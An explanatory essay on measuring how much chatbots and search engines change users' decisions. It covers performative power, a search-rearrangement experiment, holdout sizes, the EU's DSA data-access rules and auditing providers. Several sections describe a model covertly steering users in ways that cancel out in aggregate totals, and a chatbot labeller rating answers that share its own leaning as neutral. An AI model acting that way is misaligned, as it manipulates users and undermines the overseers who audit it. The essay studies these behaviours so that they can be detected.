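Outside researchers may need to recruit thousands of people to test a chatbot's influence, but the provider already has users and can randomly assign each one a version of its model. It can therefore measure how its choices about the model change users' behaviour, as long as it can observe that behaviour.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, put a formula to the most a platform could change in this way. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by choosing a different algorithm:

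P = max (1/N) Σ E[d(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum is over the platform's N users. Here z(u) is what user u does under the current algorithm, z_f(u) is what that user would do under another algorithm f, and d is the distance between the two. E averages over chance, and the maximum is over every algorithm f that the investigator considers available to the platform.

Suppose a chatbot recommends fund A, and d is 1 if a user would buy a different fund under the alternative and 0 otherwise. If the chatbot recommended fund B instead, 8% of users would buy a different fund. If it stopped recommending funds, 5% would. With only these two alternatives, P is 0.08. An investigator who could test only what happens when the chatbot stops recommending funds would still know that P is at least 0.05.

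A footprint is the change a model has caused, while performative power is the change its provider could cause. A provider may have a lot of power without using it, and Hardt and colleagues stress that power is not the same as harm. They propose using performative power to flag markets that deserve investigation. The measure is attractive to a regulator because it requires estimating only a causal effect, without defining the market or knowing how the algorithm works.

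In their theoretical model, competition reduces performative power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. But firms that act together regain the power of a monopoly. Suppose ten chatbots each advise a tenth of all savers, and each chatbot's recommendation changes 20% of its users' purchases. Each provider alone could change only 2% of all purchases. If all ten models favor the same product, together they change 20%, even if the companies have no agreement. A regulator who assessed each provider separately could miss this combined effect.

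### A lower bound from search advertising

Any one alternative gives a lower bound, so investigators can reuse effects that other researchers have measured. Hardt and colleagues took theirs from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Search engines rank ads by a score, so the study compared ads that narrowly won the top position with ads that narrowly missed it. These ads should be otherwise similar, so a jump in clicks at the threshold is probably due to position.

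Moving an ad from second position to the top added 0.0048 clicks per appearance, an increase of about 21% over the second-position average of 0.0233. A search engine could swap the top two ads on every page, so its performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048.

This step from one ad to the whole population assumes that what one person sees does not affect what another clicks. The assumption is reasonable for ads in private searches but less so for stock tips, which can move prices for everyone.

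### Rearranging search results for 85 volunteers

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power with an experiment that needed no help from the search engines. They were studying an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites in its search results and placing its own shopping service in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The harm to rivals depends on how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page.

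The researchers built a Chrome extension and recruited 85 volunteers, who used it between September 2023 and January 2024. Whenever a volunteer searched on Google, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random, moved or hid the relevant items and then revealed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, and volunteers in a trial run gave no sign of noticing. The extension could leave the page unaltered or use one of six other arrangements. Three swapped two of the top three ordinary results, one hid the shopping boxes, one hid the shopping boxes and the ads, and one hid both and swapped the top two results. A repeated search kept the same arrangement.

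The extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers dropped clicks from each volunteer's first four days, when the volunteer might still have been thinking about the study, and clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the items. That left 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

| Change to the page | Google searches covered | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap it with the second result | All | 44% |
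| Swap it with the third result | All | 63% |
| Add a shopping box | Those with a shopping box | 23% |
| Add ads and a shopping box | Those with a shopping box | 44% |
| Swap it with the second result and add a shopping box | Those with a shopping box | 53% |
| Swap it with the second result and add ads and a shopping box | Those with a shopping box | 66% |

(The extension never added anything to a page. The researchers measured the effect of adding a box by comparing pages that had one with pages where the extension had hidden it.)

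Across all Google searches, the top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it was second, so position accounted for 19 of the 43 points. Relevance also mattered, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there. This drop was larger for searches with more candidate results, perhaps because the top few were then about equally good. The researchers do not claim that this pattern is causal, but it fits the idea that a model has most influence over choices between similar options.

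Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated the effect on a rival shopping site by multiplying three numbers. If 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results, and a change to the page diverts 53% of this last group, then Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. (The 53% is a cautious average for the two positions, based on the 66% in the table.) One could estimate a chatbot's effect on votes the same way, by multiplying the share of people who ask it by the share of those who change their minds.

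Random assignment makes the estimates reliable for these volunteers, but the researchers recruited them personally or by email, so other people might respond differently. The combined effects are also less certain than those of the simple swaps, because only 3.2% of the recorded events involved a shopping box, leaving a few hundred clicks at most for a typical arrangement.

### Changing a chatbot's answers from outside

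A browser extension could alter the chatbot answers that volunteers see. If a volunteer asks for a savings account and the chatbot lists four, the extension could reorder the list or hide one option. With the volunteer's consent, it could also send the question to a different model and show that model's answer. Comparing the volunteers' choices would then show how much those choices depend on the order of a list or on which model wrote it.

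Experiments that use a browser extension to change what volunteers see are harder to run on chatbots than on search engines. A search engine returns separate items that are easy to move, but a chatbot may recommend a bank account in the middle of a paragraph, and rewriting that paragraph might change more than the recommendation. Many people also use chatbots through phone apps, which a browser extension can't alter. An extension can record a click on a search result, but a volunteer may open the recommended account at a bank a week later, so the researcher would have to ask about it or get permission to see bank records.

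Conversations also affect one another. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could assign each search to a treatment separately because they assumed that rearranging one page would not change how someone behaved in later searches. That assumption is doubtful for a chatbot that remembers past conversations, so each person would have to stay in one treatment for the whole study. With 80% power, 45,625 independent clicks split into seven equal groups are enough to detect a difference of about 2.5 percentage points when rates are near 50%. If the same 85 volunteers were split into two groups and each made one yes-or-no decision, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 31 points.

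### How large a holdout has to be

A provider doesn't have this shortage of people. Suppose it wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot changes a yes-or-no choice that people make about half the time, and it wants to detect a difference of half a percentage point. With the same 80% power and two equal groups, the number of people in each group is

n = 0.5 × (2.8/0.005)² = 156,800

The provider can also keep a small holdout group on the old version and compare it with everyone else. The larger group adds almost nothing to the uncertainty, so a holdout of about 78,400 users is enough. Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU.

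Only people who face the choice count towards these totals. If 1% of users ask about a certain pair of funds during the trial, the holdout needs 7.8 million users to include 78,400 who ask. That would be about 5% of ChatGPT's search users in the EU. Holding back that many would be inconvenient but not impossible for a company that wants to move everyone to its new model.

The provider knows who received which answer, but it's usually harder for it to find out what they did, because people vote, trade or hire elsewhere. Before its April 2025 update, OpenAI had a comparison group but looked at ratings and usage, not at later decisions. A provider could survey both groups a month later. If one person in ten replied, it would need to invite ten times as many people as it needed replies, and the comparison could still mislead if the new version affected who replied.

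Two developments may give providers a better view of what people do. When an AI agent places an order, the provider has a record of the purchase. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI has announced that companies will be able to advertise within ChatGPT across Europe. Online advertisers commonly report sales to a platform to learn which ads worked. Both developments would reveal much more about purchases than about votes or hiring decisions.

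If two versions of the model both favour fund A, comparing them would reveal no difference, however large the holdout group. The provider could measure the leaning itself by showing the holdout group both funds in random order without recommending either.

To limit copying between the two groups, the provider could assign whole towns instead of individuals, so that most of a person's friends have the same version. But people in the same town tend to decide alike for other reasons. With 1,000 users per town and a correlation of 0.01 between the decisions of any two of them, the provider would need about 11 times as many people as when assigning individuals, or 1.7 million in each group. The experiment would still miss effects that spread nationally, such as changes in a fund's price.

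### Steering that cancels in the totals

A chatbot that gives different people different advice can change many decisions without changing the overall totals. Suppose savers choose funds A and B equally often. A new version of a chatbot then recommends A to the half of its users it classifies as cautious and B to the other half. In both groups, 60% now buy the recommended fund. A's overall share is still 50% (half of 60% plus half of 40%), so overall sales figures don't reveal the chatbot's influence.

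A simple holdout comparison would miss the effect too, because A's share is also 50% in the holdout. But the provider can run the new version on the holdout's questions, without showing anyone the answers, to learn which fund it would have recommended to each person. About 50% of the holdout will have bought that fund, compared with 60% of the people who saw the recommendation. About 400 people per group are enough to detect a ten-point difference. The provider should use each person's first question, since later questions may depend on the answers people have already seen.

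Performative power includes this kind of steering because it averages the size of each person's change, regardless of direction. In the example, the chance of buying A rises by ten percentage points for half the users and falls by ten for the other half, so the average change is zero but the average size of the change is ten points.

Personalisation can also increase the power itself. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in their model, a monopoly reaches the maximum possible power when it can set a separate rule for each user. Suppose every candidate for an exam is willing to study for up to ten extra hours to pass. A single pass mark changes the behaviour only of those within ten hours of reaching it, because the rest would either pass without extra study or not try. If the examiners set each candidate's pass mark ten hours above their current level, everyone would study for ten hours.

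### What conversation logs add

Outsiders who study trading usually know what people bought but not what a chatbot told them. However, one of China's largest AI services gave Ecker and colleagues data on its users' conversations, and they identified over 1.7 million questions about stocks from the first half of 2024.

The logs record what people ask about and when. The number of questions about a company was related to its size, recent performance and media coverage. Questions increased on days when companies published financial information, but mostly in line with news coverage. Lasting differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers. Two people who ask about the same stock may therefore get quite different answers, because they phrase their questions differently or because the service adapts to them. When answers differ in this way, the effects of steering on individual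 users could cancel out in the totals.

The result most suggestive of steering is that a stock's abnormal return (the part that movements in the wider market do not explain) tended to be higher on days when the answers about it were more positive overall.

The correlation does not show that the answers moved the price, because good news about a company could have produced both the positive answers and the higher return. The price could also have influenced the answers. If a stock rises in the morning, people who ask about it in the afternoon may mention the rise, and the chatbot may respond more positively. Daily figures can't show which came first. With the exact time of each answer, researchers could check whether the tone of the answers changed before the price did, but this could also happen if the chatbot reacted to news faster than investors did.

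The randomness in chatbots' answers could provide a better test. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two investors who ask nearly the same question in the same minute can receive a positive answer and a negative one. Neither the news nor the investors' tastes explain that difference. If researchers matched the logs to trades, they could compare the trades of investors who happened to get opposite answers. This would measure the effect on individual investors but not on prices, since chance differences between answers average out over many users.

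Without some form of random variation, a provider can misread its own logs. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users would choose fund A, and the provider releases a model that predicts A for everyone and recommends it. If 70% then choose A, the model's error rate is 30%, compared with 50% on the old data, although the model has learned nothing about its users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write the error after release as the sum of two parts, the error on people's old behaviour and the change in error that the release causes:

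30% = 50% + (30% − 50%)

A model can do well by reducing either part, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes learning and steering. If the provider retrains the model on the new purchases, the data will seem to confirm that recommending A was right. They compare a stable state like this to an echo chamber.

### Who can demand the data

Ecker's group depended on one company's willingness to share. In the EU, some researchers will soon have a legal right to request data from OpenAI. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with the designation, which include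 assessing and reducing risks to elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' well-being.

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. Researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study such risks or the company's measures against them. Others, including researchers at non-profit organisations, can get data that is public on the service. The public route will be of little use for studying advice, because most conversations are private. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the vetted route to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites.

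It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two, and that the company must also assess risks from "related systems", which might include the chat function. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". A voter who asks which party to choose may get an answer with or without a web search, so Stan's reading would leave out some of the advice that matters for an election.

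Researchers and companies may also disagree about what counts as data. Annabell (2026) observes in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the Act never defines the word. Platforms tend to interpret it as anonymised, aggregated datasets that they have defined in advance. A table of how many people asked about each party would fit this interpretation, but it would show use rather than influence. The results of a holdout are also an aggregated table, however. If OpenAI has already compared two randomly chosen groups, a researcher needs only the number of people in each group and what they went on to do. But Article 40 gives access to data, and doesn't obviously oblige a company to run a new experiment.

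The purpose of the research also limits access. A study of votes can be justified directly by the risk to elections, while one of fund purchases would need a less direct argument, for example that steering threatens consumer protection, which the Act includes among fundamental rights.

The EU's AI Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it lets the Commission demand documents from them and run its own evaluation of a model. An evaluation could show how a model answers but not what its users then did. The AI Act gives outside researchers no right comparable to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote, but a general chatbot with an accidental leaning would not normally qualify. Systems that screen job applicants are also high-risk, and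 the Act requires them to log events automatically. Employers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, so an auditor could compare the system's recommendations with the people the employer hired.

### Studying logs without reading conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, their debts and their politics, so handing over raw conversations would itself do harm. EU law requires organisations to collect and use no more personal data than they need. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a company that identifies systemic risks under the DSA will probably also have to carry out a formal data protection assessment.

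A study of influence may need little information. In the search experiment, the extension stored the position of each click, the arrangement of the results and some facts about the page, such as whether it contained ads. It did not store what people searched for or which sites they visited. A provider could similarly have a program label each conversation with the model version that answered, the choice under discussion and the option the answer favoured, and share only the labels. Nobody could later use this data to answer questions the labels don't cover.

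The provider could then protect the totals with differential privacy, which adds random noise to them. This guarantees that including any one person changes the probability of a published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the provider chooses. With ε = 0.1, the probability changes by at most about 10%, and the usual noise for a count of people has a standard deviation of about 14.

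In a group of 157,000 people, an effect of half a percentage point is 785 people, and chance gives the count a standard deviation of about 198, so adding privacy noise of 14 makes almost no difference. In a group of 50, even a ten-percentage-point effect is only five people, and the noise would hide it. Differential privacy therefore suits large holdouts but makes it hard to search for steering in many small groups. Counting how many people chose what the model recommended to them avoids this difficulty, because it adds up personalised effects across all users.

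A provider also cannot match conversations to decisions on its own, because a broker or an employer holds the records of the decisions. Cryptographers have developed methods that let two organisations calculate a total from matched records without either seeing the other's list. A provider and a broker could use such a method to count how many people in each group bought fund A, without the broker learning who used the chatbot or the provider learning who bought the fund.

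### When the provider audits itself

These measurements depend on the provider, which may not want to find an effect. It decides which choices to study, which versions to compare, how long to wait and whether to publish. A report that a new model has no influence on voting could be true, or the provider could have measured votes badly, tested too few people or left out an unwelcome comparison.

The DSA has the same weakness to some extent. Platforms first assess their own risks, as the internet researcher Katrin Weller explained in a talk summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Outside auditors then review the company's work every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the resulting documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and built a search tool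 to help people compare them. An auditor may confirm that a company followed its procedures without learning whether its model changed anyone's decision.

A provider can make its results easier to trust without publishing its data. Before a trial, it could register the outcome and the analysis with an outside body. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of each person's group, which would reveal nothing about the people but would let outsiders detect any later change to the list. If outside researchers are given access, their agreement with the provider should deny it a veto over the results, as the agreement with pymetrics did when researchers were given access to its hiring models.

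An auditor can also test the measurement itself, for example with a placebo test that compares two groups using the same version. About 5% of such comparisons should show a significant difference at the usual level, so a provider that reports none in several hundred is either making a mistake or hiding results. The auditor could also secretly change some of the recorded purchases in a copy of the data to create a half-point effect, and see whether the provider's analysts find it. If the provider uses its own chatbot to label which option each answer favoured, the auditor should have people or another company's model label a sample too, because the chatbot may label answers that share its own leaning as neutral.

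Outsiders can check a provider's claims without its cooperation. They are unlikely to recruit the 157,000 people per group needed to confirm a half-point effect. But if a provider reported that its chatbot had no influence on a choice and the true effect were five points, about 1,600 volunteers per group would usually be enough to contradict that report.
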